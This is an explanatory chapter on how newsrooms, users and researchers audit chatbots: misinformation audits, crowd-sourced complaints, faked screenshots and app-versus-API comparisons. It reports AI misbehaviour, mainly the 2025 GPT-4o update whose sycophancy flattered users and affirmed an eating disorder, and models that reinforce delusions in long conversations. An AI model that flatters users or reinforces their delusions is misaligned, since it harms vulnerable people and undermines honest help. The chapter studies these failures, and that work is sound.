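NewsGuard has tested chatbots on false claims since 2024, at first monthly and now quarterly. It prompts them about ten claims spreading online, each in three ways. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an example of such a claim, in which pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery. A neutral prompt might ask who damaged the monastery, a leading prompt might ask why Ukraine bombed it, and a malicious prompt might ask for a social media post that blames Ukraine.

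NewsGuard then combines the results into one percentage, which can hide large differences. In this invented example, two products have the same score:

| Prompt | Product A repeats the claim | Product B repeats the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 10% | 40% |
| Leading | 40% | 40% |
| Malicious | 70% | 40% |
| Combined | 40% | 40% |

A person who asks neutral questions is four times as likely to get a falsehood from B as from A. If 90% of real questions were neutral, 9% leading and 1% malicious, A would repeat the claim in about 13% of its answers and B still in 40%. The malicious prompts also measure a different harm, because whoever writes one already knows that the claim is doubtful and the danger is to the people who later read the post.

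The real results may look more like product A's. Developments Today's *Prompt framing still breaks AI reliability* describes a NewsGuard audit of Mistral's chatbot that separated neutral prompts from the others and found errors in only about 10% of answers to the neutral ones. An audit with ten claims has few neutral prompts, so 10% could mean as little as one wrong answer in ten.

NewsGuard defends its leading and malicious prompts as "a feature, not a bug" in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*. It argues that people do approach chatbots with assumptions or bad intentions, and says it has seen all three kinds of use. That is a good reason to test all three, but not to weight them equally in an average, because the company offers no evidence that they are equally common.

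### One year of results, two opposite trends

Chatbots can seem to be getting better or worse depending on how an auditor scores them when they decline to answer. In a June 2024 audit, reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, NewsGuard counted avoiding an answer as "No Misinformation". A year later, NewsGuard (2025) reported that of 330 answers from 11 chatbots, 94 contained a false claim, 38 were non-responses and 198 refuted the claim. It counted both the false answers and the non-responses as failures, which gave a "fail rate" of 40%. Under the older rule, the rate would have been 28%.

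In September 2025, the company announced that false answers had nearly doubled in the year to August, reaching 35%. The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information* also reports that non-responses fell from 31% to zero over the same period, because the chatbots had started to search the web. Working back from "doubled" gives roughly these figures:

| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
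|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | about 18% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |
| Refuted the claim | about 51% | 65% |
| Fail rate (false or no answer) | about 49% | 35% |

The chatbots spread twice as many falsehoods, but they also refuted more, and they improved by NewsGuard's fail rate. Which trend matters more depends on the harm. A false answer about a medicine is worse than no answer, but a voter who has just read an invented quotation is better off with a chatbot that tries to check it. An audit should publish how often chatbots repeated a falsehood, refuted it or declined to answer, so that readers can decide.

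Changes between individual rounds are weaker evidence. False answers rose from 28% in June 2025 to 35% in August, but a difference of that size could be chance even if all the answers were independent. They weren't, because each round covered only ten claims. Each round also needs new claims, since reporters soon debunk the old ones, and a round of clumsy hoaxes will make every chatbot look better.

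The audit also contains no true claims, so a chatbot that called everything false would get a perfect score. Chatbots can wrongly reject true claims. In the EBU and BBC's test, Gemini told the Portuguese broadcaster RTP that NASA astronauts had not been stuck in space and that the misconception may have come from science fiction films. Two astronauts had in fact spent nine months on the space station instead of eight days. Including a few surprising but true claims in each round would help detect this kind of error.

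### The winner depends on the audit

The August 2025 report was the first in which NewsGuard published a rate for each chatbot. Four of them had also been in the EBU and BBC's test a few months earlier:

| Product | EBU and BBC: any significant problem | NewsGuard: repeated a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30% | 47% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 40% |
| Copilot | 37% | 37% |
| Gemini | 76% | 17% |

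The two audits rank the products in exactly opposite order, so a newspaper that had read only one could have recommended Perplexity or warned against it, depending on which one it read. The audits measured different things, and Gemini's weakness in sourcing hardly counts in a test of whether it treats a hoax as true.

NewsGuard's rates are also less precise than they look. The Decoder gives Perplexity's rate as 46.67%, but each chatbot gave only 30 answers, from three prompts on each of ten claims. Perplexity therefore failed on 14 of them, and one failure more or less would have moved its rate by more than three points. The 95% intervals run from about 30% to 64% for Perplexity and from 7% to 34% for Gemini. The gap between those two is probably real, but ChatGPT and Copilot differ by only one answer.

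### NewsGuard's caveats and its business

NewsGuard warns that anyone who repeats its audit weeks later will probably get different results, because new reporting appears, companies update their products, and answers vary with the user's plan, location, language and past chats. It considers such differences evidence of how chatbots change rather than of a flawed audit. This is reasonable, but NewsGuard could give the same explanation if its audit were flawed. Full transcripts and screenshots would let outsiders check the original scores even when they can't reproduce the answers. NewsGuard does give researchers some newer claims and prompts on request.

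NewsGuard says on the same page that it normally publishes only a combined rate because it thinks naming the worst product would distract from a problem shared by the whole industry, although it may name products in future. Consumers therefore can't use most rounds to choose a chatbot. The public page for NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) lists 11 chatbots tested in January but gives only one figure, "more than 28%". Readers have to submit their contact details to download the report.

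That page also invites them to ask about working with NewsGuard. The company's one-year report, NewsGuard (2025), presents it as a leading provider of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make an AI system fail). This gives it a commercial interest in the results, because bad results for chatbots make such services look more necessary. The prompts also come from the company's own database of false claims, as Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) explains. This is a reason to want someone else to check the scoring, though it doesn't make the findings false.

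### Comparing chatbots with a search engine

NPR did something similar in August 2026. NPR and two NewsGuard researchers wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread since December 2025. NPR then reviewed the answers itself, using fact-checks from NewsGuard. The chatbots refuted the false story about three quarters of the time. This result is similar to NewsGuard's figure for January, when the chatbots repeated false claims in a little over 28% of cases, but NPR's headline was that they "did surprisingly well".

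NPR was more positive because it also put the questions to ordinary search engines. It counted a chatbot as failing if its answer didn't challenge the false story at all, and a search engine as failing if the relevant links on the first page offered only false information. This rule is generous to search engines, because one accurate link is enough to pass even if the user never clicks on it. The chatbots still failed less often than the search engines, but the AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often than the links.

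None of the other audits in this section had such a baseline, so a reader can't use them to decide whether to go back to a search engine. A baseline would also help NewsGuard compare its rounds, because if the chatbots and the search engines both did worse in the same month, the claims were probably harder.

The summaries are difficult to compare. Google showed one for 27 of the 30 questions, but Microsoft Bing did so for fewer than half, so Bing's rate is based on 14 answers at most. Bing may also show a summary only for certain kinds of question. As with refusals, an auditor has to decide whether to count a missing summary as a success, a failure or neither.

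Google objected to the method, telling NPR that such queries are "rare" and that many of the failed answers offered useful context and links. The objection about rarity is fair if someone quotes NPR's rate as the error rate of Google searches. It matters less to a person who has just seen the story about the monastery and wants to know if it is true.

The failed queries that NPR sent to Microsoft no longer produce an AI summary. If NPR repeated its 30 questions, Bing would probably do better, even if it handled other false stories as badly as before. Auditors who plan a second round should keep some questions secret.

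In an analysis published in August 2026, the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact (2026) asked several chatbots about false claims before and after its own fact checks appeared. It got misinformation both times. The errors after publication are more telling, because by then a correction was available for the chatbots to find.

### What a fixed list gains and loses

The audit found a sourcing problem in nearly three quarters of Gemini's answers, compared with a quarter or less of each rival's. A single reviewer couldn't have found this difference, because it took putting the same questions to several products and collecting hundreds of answers from each. All four products also made basic factual errors at every broadcaster, so one reporter's bad luck or a weakness in one language can't explain the errors.

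A drawback of fixed question sets is that every conversation ends after one answer. NPR quotes Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, who advises users to ask a chatbot to look at the evidence again because the second answer is usually better. If he is right, single-question audits overstate the errors a persistent user would end up with. But Bing's behavior got worse over Roose's two-hour conversation, and no list of separate questions would have revealed that. An auditor could test Caulfield's advice by sending the same follow-up message after every first answer and scoring both answers.

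Fixed questions also can't include each user's own records. Fowler's changing heart grades depended on ten years of data from his watches, and 22 teams wouldn't have the same personal records to ask about. A newsroom could give them all one volunteer's data, but the results would then cover only that volunteer's case.

The EBU and BBC's form had a comments box, and journalists used it and their later analyses to describe unexpected faults that would not have shown up in the ratings. For example, the Georgian broadcaster GPB asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Perplexity found nothing about it on GPB's website, 1tv.ge, and concluded that "according to 1tv.ge, Elon Musk did not use the Nazi salute".

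## Complaints and screenshots pooled from many users

In September 2020, doctoral student Colin Madland posted a picture on Twitter of a video call with a Black colleague. Twitter automatically cropped pictures for previews, and the preview showed only Madland, who has lighter skin. He swapped their positions and reposted the picture, but the preview still left out his colleague. Other users then began posting their own test pictures.

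Shen and colleagues use this case to explain everyday auditing, which, unlike the newsroom audits, has no list of questions and nobody in charge. They describe four phases: someone notices a fault, usually by accident; that person tells others; the group proposes explanations and tests them; and the company, a court or the press may respond. An audit can skip a phase or end early.

Some of the Twitter tests were careful. One user made a long picture with Barack Obama at one end and Mitch McConnell, a white senator, at the other. The preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. Somebody suggested that the cause might be the ties, since McConnell's was red and Obama's was blue, so the user swapped them, and the preview still showed McConnell. This made the ties an unlikely explanation, but others pointed out that the software could be responding to smiles, glasses or contrast.

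Twitter said it had tested the software for bias before using it. It apologised after the users' tests, and it removed the automatic cropping in May 2021.

The publicity an audit gets can have little to do with the strength of its evidence. From about 2011, small business owners suspected that the review site Yelp was hiding good reviews of businesses that refused to buy advertising. They compared notes on Yelp's own forum, and the dispute led to almost 700 lawsuits, none of them successful. Guests on Booking.com had much stronger evidence. When they gave a hotel the lowest mark for everything, the site still calculated a score of 2.5 out of 10. Anyone could check this, but it got little attention. Shen and colleagues suggest that the business owners had more at stake, and that the hotel guests had no way to talk to one another on the site.

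The two complaints also needed different evidence. One example could prove that Booking.com's lowest score was 2.5. To prove that Yelp favoured advertisers, the owners would have had to compare how often it hid good reviews of advertisers and of other businesses.

### How the work divides

For *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*, Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023) collected 17,984 tweets about four such cases. One was the Twitter cropping. Another was ImageNet Roulette, an art project that put labels, often offensive ones, on people's photos. The third was Portrait AI, an app that turned photos into paintings and, users said, made people of colour look white. The fourth was the Apple Card, a credit card that users said gave women lower limits.

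The researchers sorted 1,800 tweets by hand and trained a program to sort the rest. The program was right about 88% of the time, so the shares are approximate:

| What the tweet did | Twitter cropping | ImageNet Roulette | Portrait AI | Apple Card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed an explanation or a test | 5.7% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Offered evidence | 9.7% | 52.4% | 72.5% | 3.7% |
| Spread information, such as news articles | 4.7% | 30.6% | 17.6% | 85.1% |
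| Added social or technical context | 8.1% | 3.3% | 1.1% | 10.6% |
| Reacted, often emotionally | 69.2% | 13.3% | 8.1% | 0.3% |

Only about 1,100 of the 11,323 tweets about Twitter's cropping included evidence. In all four cases, most participants tweeted just once, and in the cropping case only 6% tweeted more than once. The most frequent tweeters were mostly not the people whose tweets spread furthest.

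Li and colleagues argue that the short, angry tweets were useful because they drew the attention of journalists and companies. The tweets probably were useful, but counting each of the 11,323 as an observation of the fault overstates the evidence about tenfold.

### The update that flattered everyone

In April 2025, ChatGPT's users noticed a fault that OpenAI had failed to catch before release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline. The company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it had concluded from users' feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night as a quick remedy, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

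The fault was sycophancy, an excessive effort to please users. The model flattered them, but it also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report of a user who, as a test, pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating it, which ChatGPT wrote. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

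OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before releasing it:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of skills and behaviour | Generally good |
| A/B test, which compares versions on a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on trials by expert staff | Some said the model "felt" slightly off |
| Test designed to detect sycophancy | OpenAI had none in its release process |

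The company had to decide whether a few testers' impressions justified holding back an update with good test results. It released the update because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI's A/B test was poorly suited to detecting flattery. It relied partly on how often users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. OpenAI had also added those clicks to its training signals. If the training taught the model to win approval by flattery, a test that measured approval would count the flattery as an improvement.

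The episode is good evidence for trying a product by hand, but none of the testers explicitly reported the problem, sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI also doesn't report how often its testers had doubts about updates that turned out to be fine. If most updates felt slightly off to them, their doubts would have given the company little reason to stop this one.

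A tester with such a feeling could check it in an afternoon by counting responses. She could write 20 messages that each describe a bad plan, such as spending all one's savings on a friend's untested invention, and send them to the old and new versions. If the old version had approved of 3 plans and the new one of 14, the company would have had a number to compare with its A/B test results.

Users noticed that ChatGPT had changed even though OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance, but they couldn't tell why. OpenAI thinks that several changes, each of which had looked good alone, together weakened the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Even with full access to the model, OpenAI called this an early assessment.

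### Claude's faults in 2025

The GPT-4o update went to everyone, so users' complaints largely agreed. In August 2025, some Claude users began complaining that its answers had got worse, while others found nothing wrong. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that both groups were right.

The first of three faults began on 5 August. Anthropic's system sent some short requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long texts, which gave worse answers. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread work among its servers made the error more common, and it reached 16% of requests in the worst hour, on 31 August.

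About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The share of messages that went to the wrong kind could still be much lower, because people send many messages. If each message independently had a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 45 messages would have a 30% chance of at least one error.

The errors weren't independent, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too. Suppose 100 people each sent 20 messages during the worst hour. If the system had chosen a server afresh for every message, 97 people would have had at least one message go to the wrong server, and most would have had only a few. If it had kept each person on one server throughout, 16 people would have had every message go to the wrong server, and the other 84 could truthfully have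 reported that Claude was working normally.

Where people used Claude also mattered. Developers who reached it through Google's cloud service had fewer than one request in 250,000 misdirected.

Two more faults overlapped with the first. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The other could make the software discard the most likely next word, but only under certain server conditions. The same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next, and turning on debugging tools could change how the fault behaved. Anthropic never reproduced this fault on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change behind it on that model as a precaution.

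Anthropic says the early complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback, and its own tests didn't detect the decline. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. Complaints still helped with another model, Opus 3. They matched the third fault, and the company reversed the change on that model on 12 September.

Anthropic also denied that it ever lowers quality because of heavy demand or the time of day. Users can't check this from the answers they get, since a deliberate cut in quality and an accidental fault could look the same.

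### The same problem in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* described another month of conflicting complaints. Three separate changes had caused them:

| Change | Dates | Who was likely to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code spent less effort on reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April | People who kept the default setting |
| A bug repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | People who returned to a session after more than an hour |
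| An instruction told Claude to keep its messages short | 16 to 20 April | People using Claude Code for programming |

Anthropic wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models. But it made the first change on purpose, to shorten long waits, and it had found in its own tests that the answers were slightly less intelligent. It told users in the app about the change. Users were right that the product had become worse at some tasks, although the model itself hadn't changed.

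The bug in the second row appeared only in sessions left idle for over an hour, so a reviewer who followed the usual advice to start a new chat for every trial would have missed it. Anthropic's staff also had trouble reproducing it, because they were running an internal experiment that ordinary users didn't have and a separate display change hid the bug in most sessions. The company took more than a week to confirm the cause.

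Anthropic thanked the users who had sent reports through the app or posted "specific, reproducible examples online". A complaint such as "Claude has become forgetful" could describe many faults, but an engineer would have somewhere to start looking if the user wrote, "Claude forgot its plan when I came back after lunch, three times out of three, but never in a new session".

### Faked answers from Google

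Google released AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, to American users on 14 May 2024. Within days, screenshots of absurd answers spread across social media. Barrabi (2024), in *Get the rocks out!*, reported one in which Google allegedly cited geologists at Berkeley as recommending eating at least one small rock a day.

That answer was real in substance. The newsletter Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* confirmed that Google was suggesting people eat one to three rocks a day, an idea from the satirical newspaper *The Onion*. Google admitted the error at the end of May in its explanation, *AI Overviews*. A geological software company had republished the satire on its site, and there was almost nothing else online about how many rocks to eat. Google also acknowledged that its summaries had recommended glue for keeping cheese on pizza.

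But Google said a very large number of the screenshots were fake. It denied ever giving the dangerous answers some of them showed about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant, and depression.

News outlets differed in how they handled the screenshots. Quartz reported that Google had advised a depressed user to jump off the Golden Gate Bridge, alongside the glue and rocks examples. In a later article about Google's statement, Quartz still listed the bridge answer as a viral case, although it appears to be among the answers about depression that Google denied giving.

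Proof News' *Lessons From Google's AI Mistakes* says that *The New York Times* had to correct an article because of an apparently faked screenshot. An anonymous note from X, preserved in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2024), adds that the screenshot's creator used Inspect Element, a web browser function that lets anyone rewrite the text of a page on their own screen. The note is weak evidence about who made the screenshot, but the method is plausible, because a screenshot of an altered page keeps the real page's fonts, colours and layout.

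Other journalists avoided the problem by doing their own searches. Proof News tested users' screenshots before using them. In a story carried by Frontline, an Associated Press reporter asked Google whether cats had been on the moon and got the false answer that astronauts had met and played with cats there.

Platformer argued that the fakes hardly seemed to matter, because after the advice about rocks almost any answer looked plausible. This is a fair criticism of Google, but looking plausible is a poor reason to publish a screenshot. The fake bridge answer was far more serious than the one about rocks, and a reader who believed it would have overestimated how dangerous the product was.

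### Checking somebody else's screenshot

Many chatbots let users create a link to a conversation on the company's own site. Such a link is stronger evidence than a screenshot because a user can't easily change what the company's server displays. But the link may not show the saved memories or custom instructions that influenced the answer, and it stops working if the owner deletes it. Search summaries often have no such link.

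A screen recording is harder to fake than a screenshot, especially if it shows the settings and begins before the person types the question. Reloading the page at the end also helps, because it removes any changes made with Inspect Element. But a search summary may change when the page reloads, and a skilled forger can edit a video.

The best check is for someone else to get the same behaviour independently, even if the wording differs. Platformer's range of one to three rocks differed from the advice in Barrabi's example, but both showed Google recommending rocks as food. A successful repeat proves that the product can behave this way, even if the original picture was fake.

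A failed repeat is much weaker evidence. Suppose an editor thinks there is a probability $q$ that a screenshot is genuine. If it is, each new search has a probability $p$ of showing the answer again, and if it is fake, the answer never appears. After $n$ independent searches without it, the probability that the screenshot is genuine is

$$\frac{q(1-p)^n}{q(1-p)^n+(1-q)}$$

If an editor initially thinks a screenshot has a 50% chance of being genuine, and expects a genuine answer to reappear in one search out of five, then after five failed searches the editor should still give it about a 25% chance. That doesn't justify printing the screenshot as fact or calling the person who posted it a liar.

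The chance of a repeat may also have fallen to zero because the company has fixed the fault. Google encouraged people who saw the screenshots to run the searches themselves, but in the same post it announced more than a dozen technical changes, including limits on satire and on which queries produce a summary. Anyone who searched afterward could have failed to reproduce even the rock answer. In that case, $p$ is 0 in the formula, and the editor should stay at 50% however many searches she runs.

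When attempts to reproduce an answer fail, the editor can ask the person who reported it for the full conversation, the time and the account settings, and ask the company whether its records contain the answer. The company has a stake in what it says, but a specific denial that proved false would embarrass it more than a vague one.

### The theory that GPT-4 slowed down for winter

Real screenshots and honest complaints can still lead to a false explanation. In December 2023, many users said that GPT-4 had become lazy, giving short answers or leaving work unfinished. OpenAI acknowledged the complaints. Some users proposed that the model had learned from human writing that people work less in December and was copying them.

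One developer tested this theory through the API by sending the same programming request many times, with a system prompt that gave the date as either May or December. The December answers were slightly shorter on average, but others who repeated the test didn't find a clear difference.

The design was sensible because only the date changed. But small differences in length are hard to establish. Suppose answers average 500 words with a standard deviation of 100, and the December ones are really 25 words shorter. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% standard, a tester needs

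$$n=\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\times100^2}{25^2}\approx251$$

answers for each month. With 20 for each month, the chance is only about 12%. A small repeat that finds nothing is therefore poor evidence against the theory, just as a single positive result is poor evidence for it.

The number of theories in circulation is another problem. Shen and colleagues call users' informal explanations "folk theories" and say they shape what people test. If users separately test 20 false theories at the 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant, and users are most likely to share that one.

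Even a confirmed effect of the date wouldn't have explained the complaints, because answers that are 5% shorter in December aren't obviously the same problem as programs left half unwritten. Users could have been right that the model was leaving work unfinished even if the time of year wasn't the cause.

### Why the number of complaints isn't a rate

People post about a chatbot when it does something striking, and almost nobody posts an ordinary correct answer. The number of complaints therefore depends on how many people use the product and how willing they are to post, as well as on how often it fails. In this invented example, people are equally willing to complain about two chatbots:

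| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Users in a week | 100 million | 2 million |
| Share who get a bad answer | 1% | 5% |
| People who get a bad answer | 1 million | 100,000 |
| Share of those who post about it | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Complaints | 1,000 | 100 |

Chatbot A gets ten times as many complaints, although its users are a fifth as likely to get a bad answer.

Complaints can also multiply when the product hasn't changed. If a famous story about chatbot A makes people ten times as willing to post, complaints about it will rise from 1,000 a week to 10,000. Publicity also changes what people ask. Google says practically nobody had searched for how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread.

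Selection can also produce a false comparison between groups. The Apple Card case began when the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson tweeted that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Other customers, including Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, reported similar differences. Suppose that among 10,000 couples, the husband has a much higher limit in 1,000 and the wife does in another 1,000. The card then favours neither sex, but only the first 1,000 couples have a story that fits the news. New York's financial regulator investigated and, about a year and a half later, found no illegal discrimination against women. Some critics rejected its methods, but the tweets couldn't have shown whether the card discriminated.

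A company is better placed than outsiders to interpret a rise in complaints, because it knows how many people use the product and how many usually complain. Anthropic still had trouble recognising the early signs in both 2025 and 2026.

Company figures need the same care as counts of screenshots. Google said it had found a policy violation in fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an AI Overview. That figure covers harmful or obscene content, so it doesn't measure how often the summaries were wrong. TechSpot reports that the AI company Oumi later tested their accuracy for *The New York Times*. It analysed 4,326 searches and found that the summaries were accurate 85% of the time in October and 91% in February, after Google had moved to a newer model. Oumi used AI tools to grade the answers, which may have introduced errors.

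TechSpot also reports that users could see more than 57 million wrong answers an hour. Google handles about 5 trillion searches a year, or 570 million an hour, and a tenth of that is 57 million. The calculation relies on two questionable assumptions: that every search produces a summary, and that ordinary searches go wrong as often as the test questions, which came from a standard set.

A group of users can measure how often a fault occurs if its members test independently, like the class described earlier, and report every result, including the unremarkable ones. If 200 members of a forum asked a chatbot the same question and 10 of the answers contained the fault, the observed rate would be 5%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 3% to 9%.

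## Tests through the consumer app compared with tests through the API

A researcher with API access can send one question 200 times in an afternoon, which is much easier than getting 200 forum members to run the same test. But large automated tests can replace small, noisy hands-on ones only if the model behaves the same through the API as the product does in the app. Several teams have compared the two and often found differences, whose size and direction were hard to predict.

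### Why researchers prefer the API

Kirgis and colleagues explain that the API is cheaper and easier to use for large experiments and gives researchers control over settings such as temperature. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) cites a review of 113 studies of sycophancy, 96% of which tested models mainly through APIs.

An ordinary API request reaches the model without the rest of the product, and some features have no API version. *Challenges of Auditing* (Pu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ChatGPT's health section, which OpenAI says uses models specially trained for health questions. The triage study described earlier had to test it through the website.

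### Seven systems, tested both ways

Wang and colleagues compared seven systems (two versions of ChatGPT, three of Claude and two of Gemini) on nine benchmarks, which are standard tests with fixed scoring rules. Six of the benchmarks together contain 28,659 questions, too many to put through an app repeatedly, so the researchers used 858 that other researchers had selected as especially informative. They drew random samples from the other three. They ran each question five times through the app and five times through the API, so each system received 7,290 prompts by each route.

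The researchers' software waited until every session had the right model selected and a new chat open, then sent the prompt to all of them within seconds. A silent update was therefore unlikely to affect only one side of the comparison. The researchers also switched off memory and chat history.

| Test | API | App |
|---|---|---|
| School science | 99.0% | 98.6% |
| Arithmetic word problems | 98.7% | 97.0% |
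| Choosing how a scene continues | 94.4% | 93.5% |
| Academic subjects | 94.7% | 93.2% |
| Common misconceptions | 92.0% | 89.1% |
| Choosing the word that fits a sentence | 93.8% | 88.5% |
| Social stereotypes | 93.3% | 91.1% |
| Expert knowledge, answered in free text | 49.9% | 46.0% |
| Not siding with both people in a quarrel | 79.1% | 67.2% |

On average, the seven systems scored 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than through the consumer app (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6). All seven scored higher through the API, with gaps from 1.9 points (Gemini 3 Flash Thinking) to 4.6 points (GPT-5.4 Thinking). The quarrel test, which uses the forum posts described earlier, accounts for much of the average gap. On the other eight tests, the average gap is about 2.4 points.

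The gap between API and app scores varied widely around the average of 3.4 points. Of the 63 combinations of system and test, the API scored higher in 52, the app scored higher in 7, and the two tied in 4. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the largest gap, 28 points on the quarrel test. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 94% on the word-choice test through the API but 75% in the app. Claude Opus 4.6 had the same score both ways on school science and on common misconceptions. GPT-5.3 Instant did better in the app on two tests, stereotypes and scenes, by about 3 points each, and neither difference is likely to be due to chance. Subtracting 3.4 points from a published API score is therefore not a reliable way to estimate the app score.

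The systems also ranked differently in the app than through the API. The researchers ranked the seven systems both ways on each test, and the average correlation between the two rankings was 0.52, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. The rankings were nearly the same on expert knowledge (0.96), where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%, but almost unrelated on academic subjects (0.11), where all the scores were close together. On the stereotype test, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT-5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower in the app (90.8% to 93.9%). A reviewer who finds that the supposedly weaker model works better in the app may therefore be right.

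### Consistency, and a comparison with model versions

Test-retest agreement, the probability that two runs of the same question get the same score, averaged 96.9% through the API and 94.8% in the apps. Most of the difference came from ChatGPT, where the gap was 5.6 percentage points for GPT-5.4 Thinking and 3.9 for GPT-5.3 Instant. The gap for the Claude and Gemini systems was between 0.7 and 1.6 points.

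The lower agreement isn't entirely separate evidence from the lower accuracy. If a system has probability $q$ of answering a question correctly, two independent runs get the same score with probability

$$q^2+(1-q)^2$$

Agreement is the chance that two runs of the same question get the same score, so two different wrong answers count as agreeing. A question that the API always answers correctly has an agreement of 100%. If the app answers it correctly nine times out of ten, its agreement is 82%, so accuracy falls by 10 points and agreement by 18.

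Wang and colleagues write that switching from the API to the app can reduce performance as much as going back a full model version. The comparison is accurate about the size of the gap but misleading about the effect of going back a version. They measure a version change as the average size of the difference between GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Instant, 4.5 points, regardless of which model did better. The newer model scored 1.3 points lower on average, so going back a version would have slightly improved performance on these tests.

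### Settings that didn't close the gap

If a researcher could make the API behave like the app by changing a few settings, the gap would matter much less. The copied system prompts described earlier, which the team had for five of the seven systems, made the API about as inconsistent as the apps, but the accuracy gap remained. On the quarrel test, the prompts had very different effects:

| Share of pairs where the model didn't side with both | API | API with system prompt | App |
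|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 84.8% | 73.4% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 85.8% | 55.9% | 66.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.2% | 88.0% | 68.1% |

The prompt brought GPT-5.4 Thinking's results close to the app's, pushed Gemini's well past them, and moved Claude Opus's further away. The researchers report that the average size of the gap across all tests and the five systems went from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Averaging the 45 results in their table gives smaller figures, 3.8 before and 4.2 after, but either way the prompt didn't meaningfully reduce the gap. The temperature changes described earlier didn't account for the gap either, nor did changing the amount of reasoning, which the researchers also tried on only two tests.

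The study's biggest limitation is that the researchers couldn't confirm that the app and the API were running the same model. They matched the models by name and by the companies' documentation. If a company served a cheaper variant in the app, part of the gap would come from the model itself rather than from the rest of the app. That would change the explanation for the gap, but not its effect on users who get the worse answer.

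The ChatGPT accounts were also on an Enterprise plan, which companies buy for their staff, so the ChatGPT results may not hold for free users. The models are also no longer new, since OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, while the tests were still running. Some evidence suggests that newer models also differ between app and API. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) gave personality questionnaires to seven models through both, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, and the API versions scored lower on hostility. But a chatbot's answers to a questionnaire about itself are a poor guide to how it treats users.

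### Twenty turns with a troubled user

Benchmark questions differ from the long conversations that worry many reviewers. Kirgis and colleagues, whose study of delusional ideas is discussed above, ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, using an open-source model, Kimi K2, to simulate the user. They used 14 opening messages: five about conspiracies, five suggesting mania or psychosis, and four on other subjects, such as whether the chatbot is conscious. They sent each one to GPT-4o and GPT-5, both in the app and through the API. Research assistants copied every message between Kimi K2 and the app by hand.

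Two research assistants and GPT-5 graded each answer. They marked every instance of four negative behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and four positive ones, such as suggesting outside help, and gave each instance a strength from 1 to 3. The table shows the average total per answer from the two human graders:

| | Negative behaviour | Positive behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, API | 12.70 | 0.29 |
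| GPT-4o, app | 7.40 | 2.39 |
| GPT-5, API | 1.95 | 5.05 |
| GPT-5, app | 2.26 | 3.22 |

GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour through the API as in the app. This difference is probably real, because its 95% interval runs from about 1.4 to 9.2 points when the conversations are treated as separate samples. GPT-5 showed slightly less negative behaviour through the API, but the 0.31-point difference could easily be chance.

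Testing only through the API would have overstated how much OpenAI reduced negative behaviour in the app with GPT-5. Negative behaviour fell to less than a sixth of its previous level in the API, but to just under a third in the app.

The comparison is less strict than the benchmark study because only the opening message was identical. After that, Kimi K2 replied to whatever ChatGPT had said. This is realistic, but it means that a small early difference between app and API, such as one flattering answer, could grow over the conversation. For GPT-4o, the difference seems to have shrunk instead. The API version began with far more delusion reinforcement and escalation, but the app caught up after about 15 turns.

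The human graders agreed only moderately, with a correlation between their scores of 0.41 for the individual behaviours and 0.52 for the negative and positive totals. They agreed fairly well on whether ChatGPT had suggested outside help (0.68) but hardly at all on harmful advice (0.09). The assistants who pasted messages into the app also knew which product they were grading. But the main results stayed the same whether the researchers used either human grader's scores or GPT-5's. The study used only 14 scenarios, so the results may not extend to other kinds of conversation.

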